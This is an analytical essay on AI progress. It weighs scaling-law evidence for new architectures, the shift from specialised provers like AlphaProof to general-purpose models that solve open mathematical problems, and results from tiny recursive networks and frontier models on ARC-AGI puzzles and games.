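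In *The Bitter Lesson*, the computer scientist Rich Sutton (2019) argued from 70 years of AI research that general methods able to use more computation win in the end, "and by a large margin". Researchers who treat the available computation as fixed often get better results at first by building in human knowledge, but a more general method overtakes theirs once computation becomes much cheaper. One of Sutton's examples is chess, where programs that relied on massive search beat those built around human understanding of the game.

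The transformer fits Sutton's lesson well, even though people designed it and the design made an enormous difference. Its design includes no rules of grammar or facts about the world. Its advantages over an LSTM are parallel training and direct lookup of earlier tokens, which made additional computation more useful.

Patel and Han similarly think the main contribution of later work on models was to make larger amounts of computation usable, by keeping long training runs stable and fitting them into memory. A study that measures only the computation saved at a small scale will miss most of that benefit.

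The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied to Sutton within a week in *A Better Lesson*. He described a fashion among newcomers to AI for designing learning networks and adding massive computing power instead of designing specialised structures for computation. The transformer doesn't fit neatly into either category, because it is a designed structure but is specialised for very little.

Built-in knowledge can also improve the slope. *Coupled Scaling* (2026) cites experiments on networks that predict the forces between atoms. If a molecule rotates, the forces rotate with it, and networks with this symmetry built in had different scaling exponents for parameters, data and computation. The symmetry holds exactly in physics, so more data will never contradict it. Few assumptions about language are as safe, which may be why Sutton's lesson has held up better for language.

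### The slopes of recent designs

Only comparisons within a single study are much use for judging whether a new design changes the slope. Published compute exponents for transformers alone range from about 0.09 to 0.15, depending partly on the data and tokenizer. That range is wider than the gap Gundlach and colleagues measured between transformers and LSTMs. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026) notes that exponents seem to depend more on data than on architectural details, and that current theory only partly explains why.

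Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, propose an explanation. They argue that the loss of a large, well-trained language model takes the form

L = c₁/D^(1/3) + c₂/m + c₃/ℓ + L₀

where D is the amount of training data, m the width of the network (the length of its vectors), ℓ the number of layers and L₀ the loss that no training can remove. The exponents come from general features of these networks, such as the function that turns scores into probabilities. Details of architecture and data change only c₁, c₂ and c₃. If this is right, most new designs can only shift the curve. The formula fits three families of models well, but all three are transformers, so the hypothesis is largely untested for hybrid models.

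Measurements of hybrid models mostly point to a shift as well. In the Olmo Hybrid study, Merrill and colleagues could not distinguish the hybrid's exponents from the transformer's (0.219 against 0.213 for data, and 0.226 against 0.252 for parameters). *On The Application of Linear Attention in Multimodal Transformers* (2026) reports similar scaling trends for linear and standard attention in networks that process images. *Every Attention Matters* (2025) hints at a change of slope, since hybrids with seven recurrent layers per attention layer did well at high budgets. Moonshot's 2.5-fold figure for Kimi K3 is a single ratio, so it is compatible with either a shift or a new slope.

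The LSTM's poor slope does not extend to all recurrent designs. *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025) compared 672 models of up to 7 billion parameters, some transformers and the rest xLSTMs, a modern recurrent design without attention. For the same computation, the xLSTMs had lower loss, across compute budgets spanning almost five orders of magnitude. Among models of the best size for their budget, transformers and xLSTMs of equal size had roughly equal losses. The xLSTM did better for the same computation because its layers need less of it, so the same budget could train a larger model. This supports the efficiency reading. However, the comparison may favour the xLSTM, because both designs used a training recipe derived from an earlier xLSTM.

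Chen, Vegesna and colleagues (2026), in *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents*, show how much an architecture's benefit can depend on the training recipe. They added an operation between blocks of transformer layers that rescales the running vector and adds back the output of the early layers. With a recipe tuned for the new design, its saving over a plain transformer rose from a factor of 1.12 at 10^18 operations to 1.25 at 10^20. The improvement in the scaling slope disappeared when they used the plain transformer's recipe.

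Chen and colleagues got a larger effect by also copying a trained block of layers partway through training, which made the network deeper. The saving then rose from 1.30 to 1.55 over the same range. As a test, they trained a 7.4-billion-parameter model with eight times the largest budget used for the fit, and its loss was slightly lower than the curve predicted. They project a saving of 2.7 at 10^25 operations. These results are good evidence against the view that architecture never changes the slope, although growing a network is partly a training method.

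The new slope means that the saving grows by only about 9% for each tenfold increase in computation, compared with about 140% for the transformer's saving over the LSTM. A change this small is easy to miss. In the scaling study by Bae and colleagues, for example, the largest budget was only 20 times the smallest, and over that range the saving would grow by about 12%.

Recent hybrid models therefore look like shifts, possibly with a slightly better slope, though the existing experiments are too small to establish that. They do not resemble the change from LSTMs to transformers, which favours the efficiency reading. That earlier change supports the progress reading, because architecture mattered enormously there, but later refinements mostly made a working design more efficient and easier to scale.

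The LSTM is a useful precedent for the view that the transformer is limited. It was a practical dead end, yet the transformer's advantage over it was only about sixfold at 10^15 operations. Some existing design could have a similar lead over the transformer at scale and still look unimpressive in today's trials. Small experiments can't rule that out, which is a reason to test new designs at larger scales, but it is not yet evidence that the transformer has reached its limit. Pretraining loss also captures only part of AI's progress. Patel and Han attribute many of the gains of the past two years to reinforcement learning, which these scaling studies do not measure.

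## Mathematical proof, from AlphaProof to general-purpose models

Reinforcement learning has had some of its clearest effects in mathematics, because a program can often check whether an answer or a proof is right. In 2024 the best systems for competition problems were specialised ones that combined neural networks with symbolic software, which applies exact rules to formulas and logical statements. By October 2026 a general-purpose model was solving long-standing open problems, mostly from a single prompt. Mathematics is therefore a good test of the limits reading, which predicts that general-purpose models will keep needing outside help with the same tasks.

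### AlphaGeometry

*Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations* (Trinh, Wu and colleagues, 2024) described AlphaGeometry, a hybrid system that proves theorems in plane geometry. Its symbolic engine starts from the given facts and applies fixed rules until nothing new follows. The rules only relate points already in the diagram, and many proofs need an extra point. Suppose a triangle ABC has AB = AC, and the task is to prove that the angles at B and C are equal. Adding D, the midpoint of BC, splits the triangle into two smaller ones whose sides match, so their angles match too.

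A language model suggests these extra points. *AI for Mathematics* (2026) describes a loop in which the engine deduces all it can, the model proposes a likely point, and the engine starts again with the larger diagram. Few human proofs existed in a form the system could read, so Trinh and colleagues generated their own training data. They drew random diagrams, let the engine deduce facts about them, and traced each fact back to the points its proof required. Any point the proof needed but the statement of the fact did not mention became an example of a useful addition.

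AlphaGeometry solved 25 of 30 problems from past olympiads, but its language model contributed less to this result than it had seemed to. In *Wu's Method can Boost Symbolic AI to Rival Silver Medalists*, Sinha, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) used Wu's method, a technique from the 1970s that turns a geometry problem into polynomial equations. Combined with other classical methods, it solved 21 of the same problems without a neural network. Adding it to AlphaGeometry raised the total to 27.

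AlphaGeometry2 solved 84% of the International Mathematical Olympiad's geometry problems from 2000 to 2024, up from 54% for the previous version. Chervonyi, Le and Luong (2025), in *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2*, attribute the improvement to a better language model based on Gemini, a better engine and a richer notation. The notation could express 88% of the problems, compared with 66% before. Better search could not have solved the remaining 12%, because the system had no way to state them.

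### AlphaProof

Google DeepMind's AlphaProof covers more of mathematics because it works in Lean, a programming language for writing definitions, theorems and proofs. A small program called the kernel checks every step of a Lean proof against the rules of logic. Proofs can build on Mathlib, a shared library that contains nearly 300,000 theorems according to *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026).

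Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, modelled AlphaProof on AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess and Go. The statements still to prove take the place of the position on the board. A move is a tactic, a Lean command that transforms one of those statements. A neural network suggests tactics and estimates how far the proof is from complete, and a search program explores the possibilities. In this kind of search, the program repeatedly tries the move a with the highest score:

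score(a) = Q(a) + c · P(a) · √N / (1 + n(a))

Q(a) is the average estimate of the positions the search has reached through a, and P(a) is the probability the network assigns to a. N counts the visits to the current position, n(a) counts how often the search has tried a there, and c is a constant. The second term shrinks as n(a) grows, so the search eventually abandons a move that the network rated highly if it makes no progress towards a proof. Proofs also differ from games in that one move can split the task. Induction, for example, produces two statements that both need proof, so AlphaProof scores that branch by the harder of the two.

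Lean also supplied the training signal. Hubert and colleagues used a Gemini-based model to translate about a million problems from ordinary language into about 80 million Lean statements. Some translations were wrong, but the system could still try to prove or disprove them. AlphaProof attempted proofs and disproofs, Lean checked them, and the network learned from those that passed. For especially hard problems, AlphaProof also generated many variants and trained on those.

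### The olympiads of 2024 and 2025

The International Mathematical Olympiad gives high-school students six problems, worth seven points each, in two sessions of four and a half hours. In July 2024, Google DeepMind (2024) announced that AlphaProof and a new version of AlphaGeometry had together solved four of the six. They scored 28 points, which is silver-medal level and one point short of gold.

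The systems had more help and more time than the contestants. Experts first translated the problems into formal language by hand. AlphaGeometry then solved the geometry problem in 19 seconds, but AlphaProof took up to three days on some of the others. AlphaProof solved three problems, including the hardest in the contest, and failed on both combinatorics problems.

A year later, general-purpose reasoning models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems, for 35 points and a gold-medal score. They read the problems as the students did and wrote their proofs in ordinary language, within the contest's time limits and without Lean. No olympiad tests long-term memory or work in the physical world, so Scientific American went too far in calling the skills involved exactly the ones that AGI requires. The term "general-purpose" also needs some qualification, because Google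 DeepMind had given its Gemini model extra training on mathematical solutions and included general hints about olympiad problems in the model's instructions.

Aristotle, a specialised Lean system from the startup Harmonic, also solved five of the six problems that summer, matching the general-purpose models. Those models had caught up with specialised systems without a formal language, a symbolic engine or a translator, and they could also write code and answer questions about history.

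### Open problems in 2026

Olympiad problems have known solutions, and contestants can solve them in a few hours. In 2026 the comparison moved to research problems. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (2026) describes an early success for a specialised approach, in which an agent searched for Lean proofs and solved 9 of 353 open problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős, at a few hundred dollars per problem.

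Also in May, an OpenAI model resolved a much better-known Erdős problem, which asks how many pairs among a set of points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. According to eWeek's *OpenAI's Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem*, OpenAI described the model as a general-purpose reasoning model, neither trained specifically for mathematics nor designed to search through proof strategies. General-purpose models were still unreliable on research questions. Howlett (2026) reported in *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* that in June the best model got six or seven of ten research-level problems right in the second round of the First Proof test.

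In August OpenAI announced that an early version of GPT-6 Astra had solved ten open problems. The tokens needed to find all ten solutions would have cost about $2,000 at the company's public prices for an earlier model. According to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, the model found the arguments, people used it to prepare the manuscripts, and the model then wrote a Lean version of each proof.

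The largest release came on 6 October, when OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, covering 372 problems. The model had attempted about 4,000 problems, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI releases findings on hundreds of math problems* (2026). Dent's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (2026) reports that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says the average result took roughly as much computation as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, the company's premium service.

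*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) breaks the results down further. OpenAI counted 63% of the 372 problems as fully solved and reported results for special cases of another 27%. The model therefore fully solved about 6% of the previously unsolved problems it attempted. Only 78 of the results were counterexamples, which a computer can sometimes find by trying many cases. Most of the others were general proofs. One of them established the first zero-free strip for the Riemann zeta function, a result about how regularly prime numbers are spaced. That proof did not come from the standard procedure and probably took far more than three hours of computation.

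The Xena blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) reports that about 45% of the manuscripts came with Lean code. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts, none of which had Lean code, the day after releasing them. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026).

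General-purpose models also took over much of the work of translating proofs into Lean. Hales recalls that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, on the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 work-years and 500,000 lines. In September 2026 Anthropic announced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which took AI 11 days and 13 million lines. By November, ordinary mathematicians could do such work themselves. In *Lean for the working mathematician*, Taylor (2026) explains how any mathematician who subscribes to a frontier model can verify their own papers.

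### Dedicated provers since 2025

Dedicated Lean systems also kept improving. Axiom's AxiomProver solved 8 of the 12 problems in the December 2025 Putnam, a difficult American university contest, while it was taking place, according to a timeline on Lean's website. Wizwand, which collects benchmark scores, lists ByteDance's Seed-Prover 1.5 at 87.9% on a set of past Putnam problems. Xena reports that by November 2026 Axiom had also produced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups. The original proof took mathematicians decades and thousands of pages.

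ProofBench allows a direct comparison. According to Epoch AI, it has 100 private problems at advanced undergraduate or graduate level, and a system has up to 40 turns to produce a proof that Lean accepts. The table shows some results from Vals AI's *ProofBench leaderboard*.

| System | Kind | Problems proved | Cost per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | General-purpose | 100% | $0.56 |
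| Claude Opus 5.5 | General-purpose | 100% | $0.96 |
| AlephProver | Dedicated | 100% | $9.35 |
| GPT-6 Astra | General-purpose | 99% | $1.71 |
| Aristotle | Dedicated | 86% | Not listed |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | General-purpose | 83% | $1.44 |

At this level the dedicated systems no longer have an advantage, and AlephProver costs about 17 times as much as the cheapest general-purpose model with the same score. But several systems get everything right on this test, so it cannot show which is best at harder problems.

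On harder problems, a dedicated prover still led. Lean's developers host a leaderboard for difficult formal proofs. Seed Prover ranked first around June 2026, with 45 problems solved, and Axiom Prover ranked first in November, with 264. Participants submit their own solutions, so a high rank may partly reflect how much computation a company chose to use. The selection of problems also puts one dedicated system, Aristotle, at a disadvantage. Lean acknowledges that the organiser usually drops a problem if a single query to Aristotle could solve it.

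*AIProver* (2026) provides better evidence that specialisation still helps. It tested systems on 771 theorems whose proofs had no public Lean version, and counted a translation as correct only if it preserved the meaning of the theorem and the reasoning of the proof. The best results came from a general-purpose model with specialised software around it. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, succeeded on 41.9% of the theorems by itself and on 79.8% with AIProver as an add-on. OpenAI's Codex rose from 34.1% to 62.4%. The dedicated network inside AIProver reached only 36.7%, although this still beat Aristotle.

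### Finding a proof and checking one

In AlphaGeometry and AlphaProof, symbolic software helped find proof steps and ensured that they were valid. The general-purpose models took over only the first role. AlphaGeometry's deduction engine found most of the steps in a proof, and each was valid because the engine could apply only valid rules. In AlphaProof, a search program decided which tactics to try and Lean checked them. The gold-medal models of 2025 searched within their own written reasoning, trying an approach, noticing that it had failed and starting another, without an outside search program or deduction engine.

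This is what Sutton's bitter lesson would lead one to expect, and it counts against the limits reading. By mid-2025, language models could solve olympiad problems without a separate logical engine, and by the autumn of 2026 they could do the same for many research problems. In early 2024, it was still reasonable to argue that a language model could suggest ideas but needed such an engine to do the deducing.

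Specialised search can still save money. In the study of Erdős problems, a basic agent that alternated between writing a proof and running Lean solved the same nine problems as the more specialised agent, but cost more on the hardest ones. This fits the view that specialisation makes solving problems more efficient without extending the range of problems that can be solved.

Lean still did the checking. A language model checking its own proofs may miss the same mistake twice, whereas Lean's kernel accepts a step only if it follows from the rules. Long arguments are especially prone to small errors, such as the sign error in October. Checking can also help a model find proofs. On ProofBench, a model can run Lean, read the error messages and correct its work.

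Lean cannot check whether someone has stated the right theorem. In a short example from Xena, the code defines Fermat's Last Theorem as the claim that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers when n is at least 3. This claim is false in Lean, where the natural numbers include 0, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts the definition but would reject any proof of the claim. For about 38 of the 290 OpenAI theorems that came with Lean code, the code did not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had not claimed that it did, and some of these files prove an intermediate result.

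The amount of human reading this requires varies a great deal. Leech and colleagues note that the Lean statement of the zeta result is nine lines long and uses Mathlib's own definition of the function. A reader would have to go through about 5,600 lines of definitions to confirm that Axiom's theorem is the intended one. The size of a proof can also be an obstacle. Xena's post reports that its author ran out of memory trying to check Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and succeeded only after the company lent him a machine with 96 processor cores.

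The continued use of Lean, which some people see as a sign that neural networks are not enough, supports only the weak form of the limits reading, because mathematicians also use Lean to catch mistakes in their own long proofs.

### Whether the success carries over

Mathematics suits reinforcement learning unusually well because a computer can check numerical answers and Lean proofs, so a company can score millions of attempts without paying anyone to read them. Most work can't be scored this way; nobody can tell within a minute whether a business strategy, a diagnosis or a novel is good. A model might therefore become superhuman at mathematics and remain mediocre at much of what AGI would have to do.

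There is evidence for this objection. GPT-6 Astra, for example, did far better on research-level mathematics than on tests of AI agents. Some parts of mathematics are also hard to score. OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck told The Washington Post (2026) in June that the models' weakness was understanding why they were working on a problem, and that they "don't have broader agendas". The October results fit this description, since the model worked on problems that people had already posed.

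The Lean leaderboard accepts any correct proof, however unreadable, and does not measure whether others could reuse the code. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) say that AI has become remarkably good at proving theorems, but fear that a rush to formalise everything would probably do lasting damage. A good library depends on definitions that will serve later work, and Lean's kernel cannot check whether they will.

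On the other side, the gold-medal proofs of 2025 were several pages of prose that human graders had to read, because a program could not simply mark them right or wrong. This suggests that training had already produced some skill beyond what automatic checks measure directly. *AI Math Reasoning* (2026), a summary of an OpenAI podcast, reports Bubeck and his colleague Ernest Ryu's view that progress in mathematics can transfer into research tools. de Moura (2026), in *Lean*, gives an example of transfer in the opposite direction. A general-purpose AI with no special training in theorem proving rewrote a widely used compression library in Lean and proved the new code correct. This is impressive, but computers can also check results in programming, so it is little evidence of how AI would perform on tasks without such checks.

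If the objection is right, the obstacle is a shortage of reliable feedback, and a new architecture would not remove it, because a hybrid model or a successor to the transformer would also need a score to learn from. The objection gives reason to doubt that reinforcement learning will reach every kind of work at the same pace, and it matters most for definitions such as OpenAI's, which cover most paid work. Within mathematics, the evidence favours the progress reading, because general-purpose models acquired an ability that had recently seemed to need a specialised system, then used it on problems that no one had solved.

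## ARC puzzles, tiny specialised solvers and GPT-6 Astra

General-purpose models that prove theorems were trained on a great deal of mathematics. The AI researcher François Chollet designed the ARC-AGI tests to remove that kind of advantage. The puzzles require almost no knowledge, and people solve them by working out an unfamiliar rule from a few examples, an ability Chollet considers central to general intelligence. For years AI models did badly on them, which supported the view that current architectures are limited. In 2025 two tiny specialised networks beat much larger language models on the puzzles, so it seemed possible that their designs had something the large models lacked.

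### The grid puzzles

A puzzle in ARC-AGI-1, the version from 2019, consists of a test grid and usually about three pairs of coloured grids. The same hidden rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second. The solver gets two attempts to work out the rule and apply it to the test grid.

In a made-up example in the same style, each first grid has several blue shapes, and only one of them encloses a hole. Each second grid shows that shape alone, with its hole filled in red. Most people would see the rule after two or three pairs. It would not help them with the next puzzle, which has a different rule.

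According to *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026), the puzzles require no knowledge beyond ideas that children usually have before age four, such as objects, simple arithmetic and basic topology. Two people who tried the hidden puzzles scored 97% and 98%. The winner of the first competition, in 2020, scored about 20% with a program that searched through combinations of hand-written operations.

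Larger language models alone did not solve the problem. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced the third version, reports that models answering without a chain of thought still did poorly on the first version in March 2026. Scores rose with OpenAI's o1 and o3 models, from late 2024, which reasoned at length before answering. Companies had changed how they trained and ran their models, and this approach works with an ordinary transformer. ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025, with the same format but rules that take more steps. People need about 300 seconds per puzzle, compared with 30 for the first version.

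### Two very small networks

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical Reasoning Model*, argued explicitly for the limits reading. They cited the theorems about fixed-depth transformers and called chain of thought "a crutch, not a satisfactory solution". Their model, HRM, has 27 million parameters and reasons in vectors instead of words. Its design, inspired by the brain, combines a fast module and a slow one. The fast module updates its vectors several times, then the slow module updates once, and the cycle repeats.

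Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025), in *Less is More*, simplified this into the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), which has a single network, f, with two layers and 7 million parameters. It works with the puzzle x, a current answer y and a set of working notes z, all in the form of vectors:

z ← f(x, y, z), six times

y ← f(y, z), once

The model runs this block three times, making 21 passes through two layers, or 42 layers in all. During training, the software then compares the answer with the correct one and adjusts the parameters. The model starts again from the y and z it has reached, up to 16 times. In effect, the network is up to 672 layers deep but stores only two, and it can correct mistakes in early answers on later passes.

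The scores below are for the public evaluation puzzles, as Jolicoeur-Martineau lists them.

| Model | Parameters | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRM | 7 million | 44.6% | 7.8% |
| HRM | 27 million | 40.3% | 5.0% |
| Network without the loop | 27 million | 21.0% | 0.0% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 671 billion | 15.8% | 1.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Not listed | 37.0% | 4.9% |
| Grok 4 | 1.7 trillion | 66.7% | 16.0% |
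| Grok 4 with added software | 1.7 trillion | 79.6% | 29.4% |

TRM beat DeepSeek R1 with about 1/96,000 of the parameters, but Grok 4 was well ahead of TRM. The comparison favours the small networks in one respect, because they trained on the example pairs from the test puzzles, with up to 1,000 rotated, reflected or recoloured copies of each puzzle. A language model had to solve each puzzle from a prompt. The answers to the test grids stayed hidden, so the training was not cheating, but the two kinds of model were doing rather different tasks.

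### The hierarchy and the loop

In *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*, ARC Prize tried to find out which part of HRM was responsible for its score. They first ran HRM on hidden puzzles, where it scored 32% on ARC-AGI-1, at $1.48 per puzzle, and 2% on ARC-AGI-2. They then changed one part at a time.

An ordinary transformer of the same size, substituted for HRM's two modules without any tuning, scored within about 5 points of HRM. HRM also used more computation, so its small lead may have little to do with the hierarchy.

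The outer loop, in which the model feeds its result back into itself, mattered much more. One round of refinement added 13 points, and going from one pass to eight doubled the score. Most of this benefit came from training with the loop. A network trained with up to 16 passes gained more than 15 points even when it made only one pass on the test.

TRM has no hierarchy and scored higher than HRM, which supports the same conclusion. TRM did, however, benefit more from the inner repetitions than HRM had. On a set of very hard Sudokus, accuracy was 56.5% when training corrected only the last steps of a block and 87.4% when it corrected the whole block.

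ARC Prize also trained HRM on the evaluation puzzles alone, without the 560 other puzzles in its training set. The score fell only from 41% to 31%, so the model had learned most of what it needed from the puzzles it was tested on. Each puzzle has a label, and the network receives only a grid and this label, without the puzzle's other examples. It therefore has to store each puzzle's rule in its parameters and link it to the label, and it cannot attempt a puzzle whose label it did not see in training. TRM inherited this design. According to *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (2025), TRM's accuracy fell to zero when researchers gave it a blank or random label.

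### A principle or a good fit to one test

These networks do more than memorise. They found rules from about three examples per puzzle, with no pretraining on text. A network of the same size without the loop scored half as much, which is evidence that repeating a computation can make up for having far fewer parameters. CompressARC, another small solver, trains a new network of 76,000 parameters on each puzzle, using no other data, and solves about 20% of ARC-AGI-1.

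The evidence that they found a general principle is much weaker. Jolicoeur-Martineau's best network for Sudoku, which had no attention layers, scored 0.0% on mazes, and the version with attention was better at mazes but worse at Sudoku. Doubling the number of layers lowered accuracy on Sudoku from 87.4% to 79.5%. Jolicoeur-Martineau suspects overfitting, but has no theory of why recursion helps more than a larger network. It is hard to see how a design that gets worse as it grows would absorb the amount of data a general-purpose model needs. Research on larger loops has continued, but *Scaling to Tens of Thousands of Test-Time Iterations with Loop-Native Attention Residuals* (October 2026) still used Sudokus, mazes and the first two ARC-AGI tests.

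Language models could also already refine their answers. Chollet and colleagues regard a chain of thought as another refinement loop, since a model can write down an attempt and then correct errors in it. On one puzzle, Gemini 3 Pro used 96 tokens of reasoning and its more thorough Deep Think version used 138,000. The small solvers refine their answers in vectors, which takes far less compute. This fits the efficiency reading better than the idea that large models could not refine an answer.

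The 2025 competition had a similar result. NVARC, a team from Nvidia, won with a specialised system that solved 24.03% of the hidden ARC-AGI-2 puzzles at $0.20 each. The team trained a language model of 4 billion parameters on artificial puzzles, trained it further on the examples in each test puzzle, and combined it with components based on TRM. For comparison, ARC Prize gave results for general-purpose commercial models on a different hidden set, where they solved a larger share at a much higher cost. Claude Opus 4.5 reached 37.6% at $2.20 a puzzle, and Gemini 3 Pro reached 54% at about $31 with extra refinement software from the startup Poetiq.

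By July 2026 they no longer needed such software. The newsletter writer Alberto reported in *OpenAI GPT-5.6* that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol solved more than 90% of the puzzles on each of the first two tests and cost very little to run.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with 135 small games. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid of cells in 16 colours and can use up to five keys, undo an action or click on a cell. Nobody tells the player what the keys do or how to win.

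In a game called cd82, for example, one key turns a container and another dips it in paint. The player has to discover that the aim is to reproduce the pattern in the top left corner. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports that Claude Opus 4.7 had seen both effects by its sixth move but never combined them into a plan. GPT-5.5 mistook the game for one about falling sand or flooding areas with colour. Both models often confused unfamiliar games with ones they knew, such as Tetris.

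The score depends on how few actions a player needs. If the median human who completed a level took h actions and the model took a, the model scores roughly

(h / a)²

for that level, with a limit on the reward for beating the human figure. A model that needs twice as many actions scores 25%, and one that needs ten times as many scores 1%. Later levels count for more.

The claim that humans can solve 100% of the games reflects ARC Prize's selection rule, which required at least two of the ten people who tried each game to complete every level. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the game logs that the average tester would have scored 48%. Alberto's figure for people, above 90%, is hard to reconcile with this estimate, which at least has a stated basis.

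General-purpose models started near zero. The table gives their scores on the semi-private games, which the public cannot see.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| March | GPT-5.4 | 0.20% |
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% |
| Spring | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra, standard harness | 62.7% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra, Provider Adapter harness | 99.9% |

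The early leader had again been a small specialised system, StochasticGoose, which won a 2025 preview competition with 12.58% on three hidden games. It used a small image-processing network to predict which actions would change the screen, and then explored. General-purpose models took about a year to beat that score, though on a different set of games.

### Memory between moves

The standard harness keeps a model's visible replies but discards its private reasoning after each move. In OpenAI's July tests, it also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning and summarised old messages instead of deleting them, the model's score on the 25 public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as many tokens.

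OpenAI had an interest in the higher figure, but its complaint was reasonable because human testers could remember their reasoning between moves. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet accepted the settings as fair because OpenAI had not developed them for the test and every customer could use them. He still ruled out software made specifically for the benchmark.

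The Duke harness, software that university researchers built around three of the public games, shows why he draws that line. With it, Claude Opus 4.6's score rose from 0.0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0.0% on another. *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026) reports that Sol scored 85.1% on the public games with a code-writing harness that had its own memory. That harness included 50 lines of instructions for building a model of the game, so some of the gain may not carry over to other work.

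ARC Prize ran Astra at six levels of reasoning effort. It published results with both the standard harness and a Provider Adapter, which preserves reasoning between requests and summarises long conversations. Costs in the table are rounded to the nearest $100.

| Effort | Score, standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, standard harness | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
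| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

Both harnesses use the same network, so the gap comes from what the surrounding software lets the model keep, not from the network's layers. Preserved reasoning may not be the whole cause. With effort set to "none", there should be little private reasoning to preserve, yet the Provider Adapter still added 61.5 points. The adapter's handling of long conversations probably matters too.

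ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should succeed with the standard harness, because choosing what to write down is part of the task. That standard is defensible, and Astra falls short of it. But the gap is poor evidence that the current paradigm needs a new kind of memory layer, since keeping more of the model's own output was enough to close it.

The games also provide little evidence about long-term memory, on which GPT-5 scored zero under Hendrycks's definition of AGI. A player has to remember what it learned on earlier levels of the same game, but does not have to remember it a month later or use it in another game.

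### Actions, costs and notes

With the Provider Adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human median on 96.0% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. The median covers only people who completed the level, so it is a harder standard than the typical tester's performance. Before the launch, ARC Prize had wrongly expected that people would still need fewer actions than AI, even if AI learned to finish the games.

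Astra was much less cost-efficient than the testers. Its best run cost about $342 per game, while testers received roughly $13 per game attempted, before bonuses. But the price of a given result is falling quickly. GPT-5.6 Sol's score of 7.8% in July cost nearly $20,000, slightly more than Astra's 99.9% two months later.

Astra also developed a shorthand for its notes. One plan reads "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", an ordered list of changes to coloured mechanisms on the screen. Another note gives the turn, the player's coordinates, whether the player is carrying anything and which way it is facing. ARC Prize describes the notes as a compact symbolic model of the game. Astra, a neural network, wrote both the symbols and the rules for using them during play. This resembles the change in mathematics, where general-purpose models took over work that had seemed to need a separate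 symbolic engine.

In a third harness, PRO-LONG, Astra could run code and wrote its own tools for each game. For tu93, a maze with guards and moving patrols, it wrote one program to find routes, another for combat and a third for the patrols. ARC Prize credits such results to the model and its tools together, because human testers had no code interpreter. A small open model that won a June prize also played by writing Python. Its developers at Tufa Labs told ARC Prize that hand-made tools had made the model worse and that it did better when it improvised.

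### Training on similar games

Scores rose from under 1% to 99.9% in six months, possibly because companies trained their models on similar games. *ARC-AGI-3* explains how a company could do this. It could have a model invent tasks in the public format and solve them, check the solutions automatically, and train on the reasoning that succeeded. After millions of rounds, a hidden task would probably resemble some of the practice tasks.

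ARC Prize believes that something like this happened with the first two tests, intentionally or not. When ARC Prize tested Gemini 3 Deep Think, the model correctly identified colour 3 as green and colour 6 as magenta, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC-AGI nor its colour code. Chollet told Fast Company that companies were "trying to guess in advance every possible task" and that he expected them to do the same with ARC-AGI-3, at greater expense. The forum thread *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) News and Discussions* quotes the interview.

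The designers of ARC-AGI-3 tried to prevent this by making the hidden games unlike the public ones and checking new games against existing ones. Two games were probably too similar if a single program could play both and was less than half as long as two separate programs.

Practice on similar games cannot explain the whole rise, because changing the settings nearly tripled Sol's score on the public games without further training. The low early scores were therefore partly due to the harness. Practice could still explain much of the remaining rise. Astra's score of 96.7% with no reasoning effort may be a sign that the games were no longer very new to it, but this is weak evidence, because the model could still reason in its visible replies and outsiders cannot inspect its training data.

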